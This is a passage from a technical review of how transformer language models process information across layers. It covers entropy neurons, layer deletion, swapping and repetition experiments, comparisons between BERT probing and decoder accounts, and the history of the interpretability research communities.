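To test this, the researchers again replaced neurons' activations with their averages, but kept the part of the logits that follows token frequency fixed at its original value. This made the selected neurons' effect on the loss much smaller, so much of that effect did depend on token frequency. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B, although in GPT-2 small the entropy neurons had a much larger influence on how far the output was from the frequency distribution.

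Pythia 410M tended to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency justified. One of its neurons moved the output towards the token frequency distribution by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This neuron raised entropy on ordinary text. On repeated passages, however, limiting it to its usual activation raised entropy, which suggests that it was making the model more confident there.

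### Repeating late layers

The most direct evidence for narrowing comes from an experiment in which Lad and colleagues ran some layers twice. They took a block of five neighbouring layers and repeated each layer immediately after itself, so that layers 5, 6 and 7 in a block would run as 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7. They moved the block through the network and measured the entropy of the final output at each position. Repeating blocks in the second half consistently lowered entropy below that of the unmodified model, and lowered it more than repeating earlier blocks did. They also ran the test with blocks of three layers.

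This shows that an extra pass through late layers tends to make the model more confident. It also fits the sharpening account, in which those layers suppress unwanted features and a second pass suppresses them further. But the result would be similar if late layers kept adding evidence for tokens that already had high logits. Suppose a block normally changes the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 1.5 and 0. If a second pass makes the same change, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the entropy falls from 0.62 to 0.44 nats even though no token's logit has decreased.

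A block of five layers is also too large to isolate the last stage. It covers about a fifth of a 24-layer model, and a block in the second half of the model usually includes many prediction neurons. One could distinguish between the two explanations by repeating only the contributions of suppression neurons, then only those of prediction neurons, and comparing the changes in entropy.

Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark results, including those of Qwen 2.5 models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage. Lad and colleagues think clearer predictions are probably the reason. The improvement makes it less likely that repetition lowers entropy only by damaging the model. It is not evidence of better calibration, because HellaSwag scores the model's choice, not its confidence.

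### Sharpening or calibration

Entropy neurons and the copy-suppression head often widen the output distribution, so "sharpening" describes them poorly. The later name in *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, "residual calibration", can include them. But the paper gives the stage's function as suppressing irrelevant features, which doesn't describe an entropy neuron. An entropy neuron lowers confidence by adding a component that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

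"Calibration" is also a stronger term than "adjustment", because it implies that confidence comes to match accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested a much larger model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, on multiple-choice questions in many languages. In every language group, calibration was best in the late-intermediate layers and worse at the final layer. Smaller models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, had described a phase in the upper layers that corrects confidence.

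The 70B model had been trained to follow instructions, which can change how confident a model is. Models trained only to predict text, like most of those in the neuron studies, may therefore not share its poor calibration at the final layer. The questions also test confidence in an answer, while Stolfo and colleagues measured confidence in the next token of ordinary text.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons could explain the change in confidence after post-training. In both base and post-trained models, it took the last-layer neurons with the largest weights and picked the ten with the most even effect on the logits. The base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but this comparison covers only the neurons' weights.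 The same neuron could fire more or less strongly after post-training, so a fuller test would compare activations on the same texts and then swap them between the two models.

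## What deleting, swapping and repeating layers shows

Lad and colleagues proposed their four stages after removing layers from trained models or changing the order of the layers. The models still worked well after changes to the middle layers, but poorly after changes to layers at either end. Other groups have run similar experiments, which differ in what they leave unchanged.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same |
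|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One or more layers add nothing to the stream | The weights and order of the remaining layers |
| Swap | Two neighbouring layers trade places | All the weights; every layer runs once |
| Repetition | A layer runs more than once | All the weights |
| Parallel running | Several layers get the same input, and the model averages their outputs | All the weights; every layer runs once |

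None of these keeps the inputs of later layers the same. If $F_m(h)$ is what layer $m$ adds when its input is $h$, then deleting layer $s$ changes the final stream by

$$-F_s(h_s) + \sum_{m>s}\left[F_m(h'_m) - F_m(h_m)\right]$$

where $h'_m$ is the altered input. The first term is the contribution lost with the layer. The sum is the change in what all the later layers add. The model's output reflects only the total, so a small effect can mean that the layer added little or that later layers made up for it. A large effect can mean that the layer did essential work or that later layers failed on an input unlike any in training.

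### Dropping layers from encoders

Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, removed layers from 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, a model like BERT with more training data. They then fine-tuned the remaining layers on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Removing the top layers cost this many points on average:

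| Top layers removed | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | −0.42 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 0.89 | 1.81 |

Some of these differences are noise. More than half of BERT's drop in performance with two layers removed comes from one task with 277 test examples. The smaller model got 14 more of these examples wrong, and that difference was not statistically significant.

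Removing the bottom layers reduced performance the most in every model. The effect of removing middle layers varied by model. BERT lost only 0.97 points without its two middle layers, while XLNet's performance dropped drastically.

The number of layers needed also depended on the task. BERT could lose its top seven layers and stay within 1% of its original performance at recognizing duplicate questions, but it could lose only one on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

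BERT's upper layers may still resolve coreference and relations, even though the model can do without half its layers on the GLUE tasks. Those tasks may need little of that information, and fine-tuning can move linguistic information into earlier layers, as Fayyaz and colleagues found. The experiment therefore shows how well six pretrained layers can learn a task, not what the other six do in the original model.

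Sajjad and colleagues also tried removing the layers that changed their input least, as measured by the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. This worked well in XLNet, where it removed layers 8 to 11, but badly in BERT, where it removed layers 3, 5, 8 and 9. A layer can therefore make a small change that later layers depend on.

### Single layers in decoders

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without any fine-tuning. They report that the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The output became very uncertain instead of settling on one token. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their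 predictions.

In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order. If layers $a$ and $b$ follow each other, the usual order and the swapped order give

$$h + F_a(h) + F_b(h + F_a(h)) \quad\text{and}\quad h + F_b(h) + F_a(h + F_b(h))$$

Swapping two neighbouring layers changes the output little if neither layer's output depends much on the other's, while deleting a layer removes its contribution altogether. We would therefore expect swaps to do less damage than deletions if neighbouring layers work fairly independently, whether or not they belong to a common stage.

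These models are "robust" only in a relative sense. They have 12 to 48 layers, and deleting just one can change as many as 28% of the top predictions, which is a sizeable effect for a single layer.

### Rearranging the middle

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT. They left the first and last few layers alone and skipped, reordered or replaced the block between them. For Llama 2 they scaled each benchmark so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model 1, and then took the median. From least to most harmful, the changes ranked as follows:

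1. Running the middle layers in parallel, three times over
2. Running them in random order
3. Running them in reverse order
4. Running them in parallel once
5. Skipping them
6. Replacing all of them with copies of the center layer

A model does better with layers in the wrong order than with those layers removed, so layers can contribute something useful even from unusual inputs. Replacing the layers with copies of a single layer does more damage than removing them, which suggests that the middle layers don't all perform the same function. But Sun and colleagues also found that the copies pushed the residual stream away from its normal range, which could account for much of the damage.

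They suggest that looping helps because some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. There is a simpler possibility. Averaging the outputs of $M$ parallel layers gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m F_m(h)$$

so ten parallel layers each contribute a tenth of their usual amount. Running the group several times restores the missing size. This would also explain why the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

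Skipping the same share of layers had a similar effect in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Why mathematics suffers more

Two other 2024 studies used pruning. Sun and colleagues describe *ShortGPT*, by Men and colleagues, as a method that exploits redundancy between layers. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, this did not hold for mathematics.

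Sun and colleagues saw the same contrast. Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and ARC, a set of science exam questions, and more slowly on commonsense tests such as HellaSwag. The researchers infer that reasoning depends more on layer order. In one GSM8K problem, Llama 2 with parallel layers set up the right calculations but wrote that 16.50 × 3 is 50.50.

The format of the tests probably explains part of the contrast. A GSM8K answer is a long text in which one wrong digit can make the result wrong. If a model writes each of 100 tokens correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 37% of the time. In HellaSwag, the model only has to choose an ending. But ARC is also multiple-choice, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

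### Late layers and later tokens

Csordás, Manning and Potts used GSM8K for most of the experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* because mathematics is very sensitive to missing layers. Their main model was the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, which they usually ran on ten problems. They first measured the ratio of the length of each layer's contribution to the length of the residual stream it is added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

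The contributions changed direction at about the same depth. For much of the first half of the model, they pointed partly against the residual stream, which would erase some of its content. In the second half, they pointed along it, which strengthens what is already there.

The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

$$\frac{\lVert F_\ell(h'_\ell) - F_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert}{\lVert F_\ell(h_\ell)\rVert}$$

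The reported effects are the largest over all tokens and problems, in case a layer matters only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the contributions of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much. Late layers therefore seem to make important changes to the prediction without building much on one another.

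In a second version, they skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The researchers conclude that these layers refine the current prediction rather than compute results for later tokens. Logit lens predictions also started to approach the final output at the same depth.

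The architecture makes some decline inevitable, because what a layer adds at one position can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers. Layer 75 has five layers above it, and the last layer has none. But this can't explain a sharp drop near the middle, since layer 45 still has 35 layers above it.

The experiment also kept the text fixed. When a model generates its own text, a late layer can change which token the model produces, and every later position can attend to that token. Late layers can therefore affect the rest of a math solution through the generated text, even if they hardly affect it through the residual stream.

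The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 showed a weaker form of the pattern, but in Qwen 3 32B the early layers mattered less than the late ones and seemed to work independently of each other. Information from earlier tokens came together at around layer 40, much of it through a single layer. Not all decoders, therefore, show a drop in contributions halfway through the network.

### Harder problems and deeper models

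If a model solves a problem in steps inside the network, harder problems should use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on the MATH dataset, which grades problems by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, where each question requires a known number of facts. For each level they used 20 examples and calculated a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

where $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later tokens. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

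The researchers also tested individual problems by replacing one token's residual stream at one layer with an average vector, to see up to which layer the model still needed the original. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation did not use later layers. The results for two-step factual questions were less clear.

Like the center of gravity, the depth score can hide small changes. Suppose 40 early layers each have an effect of 1 and 40 late layers each have an effect of 0.05. The score is 22.4. If a harder problem doubles the effect of layers 41 to 45, the score rises only to 22.5. The result is good evidence against a large shift towards later layers but weak evidence against a few extra steps.

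The architecture allows models to use more depth. When the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, later steps used later layers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problems had only a marginal effect on its use of depth. The fixed depth in large models may therefore come from how they are trained.

As noted earlier, layers match best at the same relative depth. The researchers found this by training linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. They conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers.

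This was only one pair of models. In both, the stream moves gradually from the current token to a prediction of the next one. Layers at the same relative depth could match for that reason alone, even if the larger model also did something new that the map failed to predict. Lombardo and colleagues found that extra layers in Qwen2.5 mostly lengthen the middle phase, which doesn't fit the idea that every phase stretches evenly. Depth also seems to help in practice. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after the researchers controlled for width.

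### From a robust middle to stages

Lad and colleagues use the pattern of damage to motivate their stages, not to prove them. At most, the pattern distinguishes the middle layers from those at either end. Csordás and colleagues' results are better evidence of a change halfway through the middle layers, at least in the Llama models. But several other explanations also predict that the middle layers are robust, and only their other predictions can distinguish them.

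| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Stages | The effect of an intervention changes at certain depths, where other measurements change too |
| Residual growth | The effect of deletion falls smoothly with depth, and only in models whose stream keeps growing |
| Self-repair | Predictions get worse just after the missing layer and then recover |
| Redundancy | Similar layers can stand in for each other, so removing several does far more harm than removing one |
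| Unfamiliar inputs | The damage shrinks if the remaining layers are retrained or get a more typical input |

The residual stream grows with depth in modern decoders because of where they apply normalization. Each block gets a normalized input, so before training, all the blocks produce outputs of about the same length, and the stream is the sum of these outputs. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{\ell}$ after $\ell$ layers. After 4 layers, the next layer's output is half as long as the stream. After 16 layers it is a quarter as long, and after 64 an eighth. Larger weights in later layers could offset this, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages them.

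Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, use the name "curse of depth" for the finding that many later layers contribute little to the output. The study that introduced the name proposed rescaling the normalization to help deep layers learn.

Growth of the residual stream alone would make the first layer critical and later layers increasingly dispensable, even without stages. It doesn't explain the sharp drop in the contributions of Llama's layers, or the damage from swapping the last two layers in some decoders. It also doesn't apply to BERT, which rescales the stream after every addition. Yet Sun and colleagues could skip several middle layers of BERT with only a gradual loss of performance. Most of their BERT tests included fine-tuning, so this is weaker evidence than the same result in an unchanged model.

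### Self-repair and redundancy

Self-repair makes a layer look less important than it is. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit of the right token and later layers add 3. If the later layers add 4.5 when that layer is deleted, the total falls only from 5 to 4.5. In GPT-2 small, for example, the copy-suppression head lowers a name's score less when the heads that copy the name are disabled.

Detecting self-repair requires looking at the layers between the skipped layer and the output. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, did this with six transformers for tables, which predict the missing labels of some rows from other, labelled rows. They trained a separate decoder for each layer and then skipped layers one at a time. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the predictions often got worse in the layers just after it and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN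 v2. The models could not recover from the loss of early layers. This shows that recovery can be part of the reason models tolerate the loss of middle layers, though these models are much smaller than language models and are trained on a different task.

In the same study, table models that still performed well without a middle layer were generally sensitive to swaps, whereas the language models studied by Lad and colleagues were not. Rezaei Balef and colleagues suggest that this is because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other, or because a swap disturbs two layers at once, which makes recovery harder.

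A small single-layer model for tabular data, trained to run its layer up to six times, performed almost as well as a six-layer model of the same design. A single layer that ran only once did clearly worse. This supports the idea of repeated refinement, since the looped model had no separate weights for different stages. But it only shows what a model can learn when training forces it to reuse a layer. Llama 2 was not trained this way, and copies of its center layer were the most harmful replacement tested.

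### Unfamiliar inputs

Lad and colleagues think deleting the first layer is so damaging partly because the rest of the network gets inputs unlike any it received in training. They replaced each deleted layer's contribution with zero, to keep the deletions consistent with the swaps. Replacing it with its average over many texts would keep the residual stream closer to its usual range, and comparing the two methods would show how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar inputs.

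Among the table models, TabICL and LimiX-2M process the data more thoroughly before the main layers start, and they were less affected by losing an early layer. Rezaei Balef and colleagues infer that early layers mostly convert the input to a form the later ones can use. If this is also true of language models, the damage from removing the first layer is weak evidence of detokenization in particular.

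If the problem is that the remaining layers receive unfamiliar inputs, retraining should help. But in the encoder experiments, removing the bottom layers was still the worst option after fine-tuning, and models with layers missing between the remaining ones did not benefit from more than three passes through the training data. Either the lower layers do work that is hard to relearn, or the models had too little fine-tuning to replace them.

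### Different layers for different inputs

The experiments above apply the same change to every input. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025), Li, Li and Zhou instead searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question, one that could skip or repeat layers. They tested OLMoE, which activates only part of each layer, and two sizes of Llama 3. They found a shorter sequence that still gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions a model originally got right, and a sequence that gave the right answer for more than 60% of those it originally got wrong.

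The search used the correct answers, so the second figure is not an improvement in ordinary accuracy. The search ran 200 simulations per question and rewarded sequences that gave the right answer. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. On the easier ARC questions, the Llama models originally scored between 27.8% and 76.0%, and after the search they all scored 95.8%. The identical scores suggest that the result depends more on the search than on the models.

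Chance is a less likely explanation on math problems, because they have many possible answers. On the hardest set, the search raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama from 12.4% to 47.8%. But the search still selected whichever layer sequence happened to work.

The search almost never skipped the earliest layers, and in the smaller models it mostly skipped a narrow region in the middle. This agrees with the deletion experiments. On harder problems, the larger models used early, middle and late layers more evenly, so a layer that can be skipped for one question may be needed for another. Li and colleagues take the short sequences as evidence that models "overthink", but this evidence is weakened because the search penalized length.

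### Proteins and tables

Researchers can use protein models to check whether the pattern depends on language, because these models are trained on chains of amino acids, which have no words, phrases or pronouns. Siji and colleagues examined 26 protein models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, some fill in masked ones, and some are diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted sequences.

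For the models that predict the next amino acid, the researchers repeated the Llama experiment, skipping a layer at positions up to a chosen point and measuring the effect on later positions. The other models don't process sequences in a fixed direction, so the researchers masked 15% of each sequence, skipped the layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect at other masked positions. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the remaining computation. In ESM2, a family of masked models, this pattern grew stronger as model size increased from 35 million to 15 billion parameters.

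There were exceptions to this pattern. In ESM3, which also learns from protein structure and function, skipping layers had the weakest effects in the first half. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each input, the pattern didn't strengthen with model size. Models that aren't trained to predict the next token had a second region near the start where skipping layers had weak effects.

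Siji and colleagues see a possible parallel with the stages of Lad and colleagues. But if models that don't process words have similar regions, we can't conclude from them that a language model is joining fragments or building word meanings at those depths. Deleting layers can suggest where a network's processing changes, but identifying what the network does there requires other methods.

The names of the stages can easily carry over from language models to table models even when the processing differs. Rezaei Balef and colleagues divide the processing in table models into latent mapping, feature engineering and labeling, prediction ensembling, and prediction calibration. They found prediction ensembling clearly in only two of the six models. They assign it to the layers where a decoder trained for each layer has already reached its best performance but the model's own decoder is still improving.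 The prediction is already available in those layers, and the vectors are only moving into the format of the output. In language models, prediction ensembling is supposed to be the stage where the prediction forms.

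## Whether the two accounts conflict

Both accounts could be true of the same network. The pipeline lists kinds of linguistic content in the order in which a probe can find them, while the four stages list operations in the order in which they contribute to the model's output.

### One ambiguous word

Suppose a decoder reads "After the show, the trainer fed the seal". "Seal" can be a verb or a noun, and the noun can mean an animal or a stamp. The vector at layer 0 doesn't show which is meant. An early attention head might add information from the previous word, "the", so that a probe can tell that "seal" is a noun. In the middle layers, other heads might add information from "trainer" and "fed", so that a probe can tell that this seal is an animal and that someone is feeding it. Later neurons could then use this information to raise the scores of "a" and "some", as in "some fish", and the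 last layers could adjust the model's confidence.

For the same run, a researcher using linguistic probes would report that part of speech came before semantic role, while one using the decoder methods would report local attention, followed by features, a prediction and an adjustment. The sequence is invented, but neither account rules it out.

Claims about different things seldom contradict each other, though, so the fact that both could be true is no evidence that either is. They can clash only on stronger readings, in which layers carry out the linguistic analyses in order, later layers use the results, and each operation keeps to its own depth. Any of these findings in a single decoder would then cause trouble:

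- A split word's grammatical role is readable before the model has joined its fragments. BLOOM needs until layer 17 of 30 for words in four pieces. If a probe could read the word's role at layer 5, grammar would not depend on detokenization. The test would need words whose last fragment doesn't give the answer away, as "ments" does for nouns.
- Coreference improves mostly in the last tenth of the layers. Those layers would then be doing more than adjusting a finished prediction.
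- The model settles on a word before it has the grammar that the word depends on. After "the keys to the cabinet", it might prefer "are" to "is" at a layer where no probe can identify "keys" as the subject. Because a probe can miss information that is there, this would need an intervention as well.

Testing for conflicts between the two accounts requires running linguistic probes and decoder methods on the same tokens of the same model. The linguistic probe that Lad and colleagues ran tests word sense, not parsing, semantic roles or coreference.

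### One architecture, three training tasks

The closest thing to a direct comparison predates the four-stage account by almost five years. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer transformer separately on three tasks, using the same data and starting weights each time: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translating English into German or French. The trends they found held for both language pairs, for other starting weights, and for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million sentence pairs. For translation, they studied only the encoder, which passes its vectors to a separate decoder and predicts no words itself.

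They expected the task to determine what each layer keeps. Under the information bottleneck theory, a good representation $Z$ of an input $X$ has high mutual information with the output $Y$ and low mutual information with $X$. Each task has a different output, so each model should discard different information.

To measure this, they collected 5 million vectors at each layer for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and its token. Suppose the only tokens were "is" and "was", and both were equally common. If every cluster contained just one of them, the mutual information would be 1 bit. If every cluster had a 90–10 mixture, with each word in the majority in half of the clusters, it would be 0.53 bits, and with 50–50 mixtures it would be zero.

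| Training task | Information about the input token | Information about the token to predict | Change between neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Falls with depth | Rises | No steady trend |
| Masked word | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Rises | No steady trend |
| Translation (encoder) | Falls much less | Nothing to predict | Shrinks steadily |

In the masked-word model, the input token and the token to predict are usually the same. For the third column, Voita and colleagues therefore used only positions where a random word had replaced the original. Information about the random word fell with depth, and information about the original rose. Voita and colleagues call the model's two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

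A second method gave nearly the same curves for token identity. The researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences of a word with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and counted how often a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that a vector almost certainly still determines its token at every layer. The token's identity is "lost" only in the sense that differences in identity no longer dominate the distances between vectors, which determine the clusters and nearest neighbours. Voita and colleagues think the masked-word model recovers the identity from the surrounding words. But the word itself was visible in that test, so its identity could also have stayed in the stream in a form that clustering doesn't detect.

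The measurement most relevant to the pipeline used supertags, grammatical labels that list what a word combines with on each side. In "Marguerite lost her keys", the supertag of "lost" requires a noun phrase on the left and another on the right. In the next-word model, the left part of the tag at first increasingly affected which vectors were close together. It then mattered less, while information about the right part, which concerns words the model had not yet received, was forming. In the masked-word model, the whole tag mattered less in the higher layers. Voita and colleagues connect this to the BERT results of Tenney and colleagues, in which a layer's contribution to a task increases up to a certain depth and then declines.

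The next-word model therefore represents the grammar of the text so far before it moves towards the next word, as it would if both accounts were true. It is less clear whether the grammar also fades in large decoders. Acevedo and colleagues found high syntactic similarity at every layer of DeepSeek-V3, but they used a different measure and concatenated the vectors of several tokens.

### What the training task does to the last layers

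Voita and colleagues also compared whole models using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which gives 1 when one set of vectors is a linear transformation of the other and 0 when the two sets are uncorrelated. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model.

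The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for this. The translation and masked-word models both concentrate on the current word, which they have to translate or restore. They also both see the whole sentence, while the next-word model sees only the words so far. Training a masked-word model that sees only earlier words could separate the two reasons.

How much a word's vector changed from layer to layer also depended on how common the word was. In the next-word and translation models, the vectors of common words changed more than those of rare ones. This difference faded in the upper layers of the next-word model, perhaps because those layers are working on the next word and the frequency of the current one matters less. In the masked-word model, the vectors of rare words changed more during token reconstruction, so restoring these words apparently takes more processing.

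The translation encoder is a useful control because it has the same depth but outputs no words. It has no second phase. Voita and colleagues cite a similar contrast that Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer found in recurrent networks in 2018. Phrase labels were easiest to read from a middle layer of a language model, but from the top layer of a translation encoder. The late phase therefore seems to come from having to produce a word, not from depth alone. This fits the suggestion by Fayyaz and colleagues that linguistic information appears later in ELECTRA because its last layer doesn't have to recover a specific token.

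BERT probably also has a late output phase, though it predicts the word at the current position. The pipeline account leaves this phase out. The experiment's six-layer models are too shallow to reveal four stages, since each stage would get only one or two layers. The experiment also didn't test how the models join fragments, suppress tokens or control confidence.

### Matching the stages

The two accounts line up roughly as follows. "Tested" means that researchers have compared both kinds of model with the same measure.

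| Depth | Encoder models | Decoder models | Status of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Parts of speech become readable, often from nearby words | Attention and MLP blocks join fragments and neighbouring tokens | Only suggested |
| Middle | Syntax and much of meaning are easiest to read | Word sense and other abstract features are easiest to read | Only suggested |
| Late | Information about the word to restore increases | Information about the next token increases | Tested, in six-layer models |
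| Last | No known equivalent | Neurons and heads adjust scores and confidence | Not tested |

The early stages may not match as closely as they appear to. Voita and colleagues measured how much neighbouring words determine which vectors are close together. In the masked-word model, this influence rose until layer 2 and then fell. In the next-word model, the influence of the previous word declined as information about the next word formed. One could test the match in a decoder by disabling the heads that join word fragments and checking whether part-of-speech probes lose their early gains, even on single-token words.

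For the middle layers, Tikhomirova and Wulff measured the same word properties in both kinds of model and found a partly shared order. This is evidence that the models arrange content similarly, but it doesn't show that their layers perform the same operations.

Coreference has no row because the four-stage account doesn't assign it to a stage. In the 24-layer BERT, its center of gravity is 15.8, about two-thirds of the way up. Prediction neurons are becoming more common at that relative depth in a decoder. This doesn't show that decoders resolve pronouns while they form predictions, since a decoder often has to resolve a pronoun at a later token.

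### What each method cannot detect

Linguistic probes could not have found the last decoder stage, even in a decoder, because their labels describe the input and that stage changes the output. Suppose the input is "Marguerite lost her keys in" and the last layer lowers the probability of "Toronto" from 0.87 to 0.77. "In" is a preposition either way, so the probe's score stays the same and the layer's differential score is zero. Cumulative probing therefore cannot distinguish a layer that only adjusts confidence from one that does nothing. Tenney and colleagues also probed BERT with all the words visible, so the model had no masked words to predict.

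Reading the middle layers through the output matrix has a different gap, because the matrix scores only vocabulary tokens and no token means "subject of this verb". Grammar shows up only where it affects the next word. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", a decoder needs to know that "keys" is plural to predict "are". But the word after "keys" is "to", which could also follow "key", so the top predictions at "keys" may show no trace of the plural. At "cabinet", the lens might rank "are" above "is", which would show the result of the analysis but not where the model carried it out. The early guesses with the right part of speech in *interpreting GPT* also concern the grammar of the next word rather than the current one.

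Multiplying by GPT-2 small's output matrix loses very little information, because only about a dozen input directions have almost no effect on the scores. A linear probe trained on all the scores could therefore recover most of what a probe on the normalized vector could. Syntactic information is lost when researchers reduce the scores to a few top tokens or to an entropy. Training syntactic probes on all the scores would not reveal anything that ordinary probes miss, but it would show that the gap comes from how researchers read the lens.

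### How independent the findings are

If two groups found a similar order without knowing of each other's work, each result would lend some support to the other. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that developed separately. Researchers in language processing were publishing studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016, and they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, and its researchers turned to language models in 2021. Many of them came from outside language processing, often because they thought language models could pose an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many in the older community didn't know about it.

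When the newer group began publishing at academic conferences, members of the older one complained that it was reinventing known methods and rediscovering known results. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, but their account is partly one side's view. Both had published in the older field before 2021, and much of their evidence for the dispute is social media posts.

They also point out that "mechanistic" has come to describe who did the research more than how they did it. In the narrowest technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim. By that standard, the line between mechanistic and other research doesn't match the line between the decoder and BERT accounts, because Elazar and colleagues intervened on BERT, while the neuron counts and logit-lens curves for decoders are correlational.

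The citations suggest limited contact between the two lines of work. Elhage and colleagues never name Tenney in their running text. They mention a review of BERT research only to note that such work had mostly not focused on MLP layers. They also name Bolukbasi and colleagues, who warned that BERT neurons can seem easier to interpret than they are, and Dai and colleagues, who looked for neurons that store facts. They credit Coenen and colleagues with results related to their own neurons that respond to "die" in one language. The paper they mean is probably *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, which reports separate syntactic and semantic subspaces and fine distinctions between word senses. None of these references concerns the order of processing across layers, though Elhage and colleagues could have encountered the pipeline idea in the review.

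The June 2025 revision of Lad and colleagues' paper includes a paragraph on BERT research. Apart from BERT itself, the paragraph cites seven studies, all about redundancy or dropping parts of a model, and three of them are on decoder models instead of BERT. The reference list includes neither the pipeline paper nor the 2019 comparison of training tasks. The paper does mention "a shift from syntactic to semantic representations with depth", but it cites Elhage and colleagues and a study of multilingual models for this. Elhage and colleagues describe a shift from tokens to abstract concepts, which isn't quite the same.

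A missing citation doesn't prove that a researcher was unaware of a result, and the two lines of research were not completely separate. Lad and colleagues cite two later papers that Elena Voita co-wrote, one of which is their source for the heads that join fragments. The decoder studies also share authors. Wes Gurnee, a co-author of the four-stage paper, was first author of two of the neuron studies it builds on, and Neel Nanda co-wrote both of those studies and *Softmax Linear Units*.

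Both groups also had reason to expect simple, local features first and abstract ones later, because researchers had already seen this order in image-recognition networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the early probing results echoed those findings, and Elhage and colleagues compare the layers they studied to those of vision models. Agreement on that part of the order is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if neither group had expected it. The shift towards the output in late layers may be better independent support, because the two groups found it in different ways. Voita and colleagues clustered vectors from small models they had trained themselves, while the decoder researchers applied the output matrix to the intermediate vectors of existing models.
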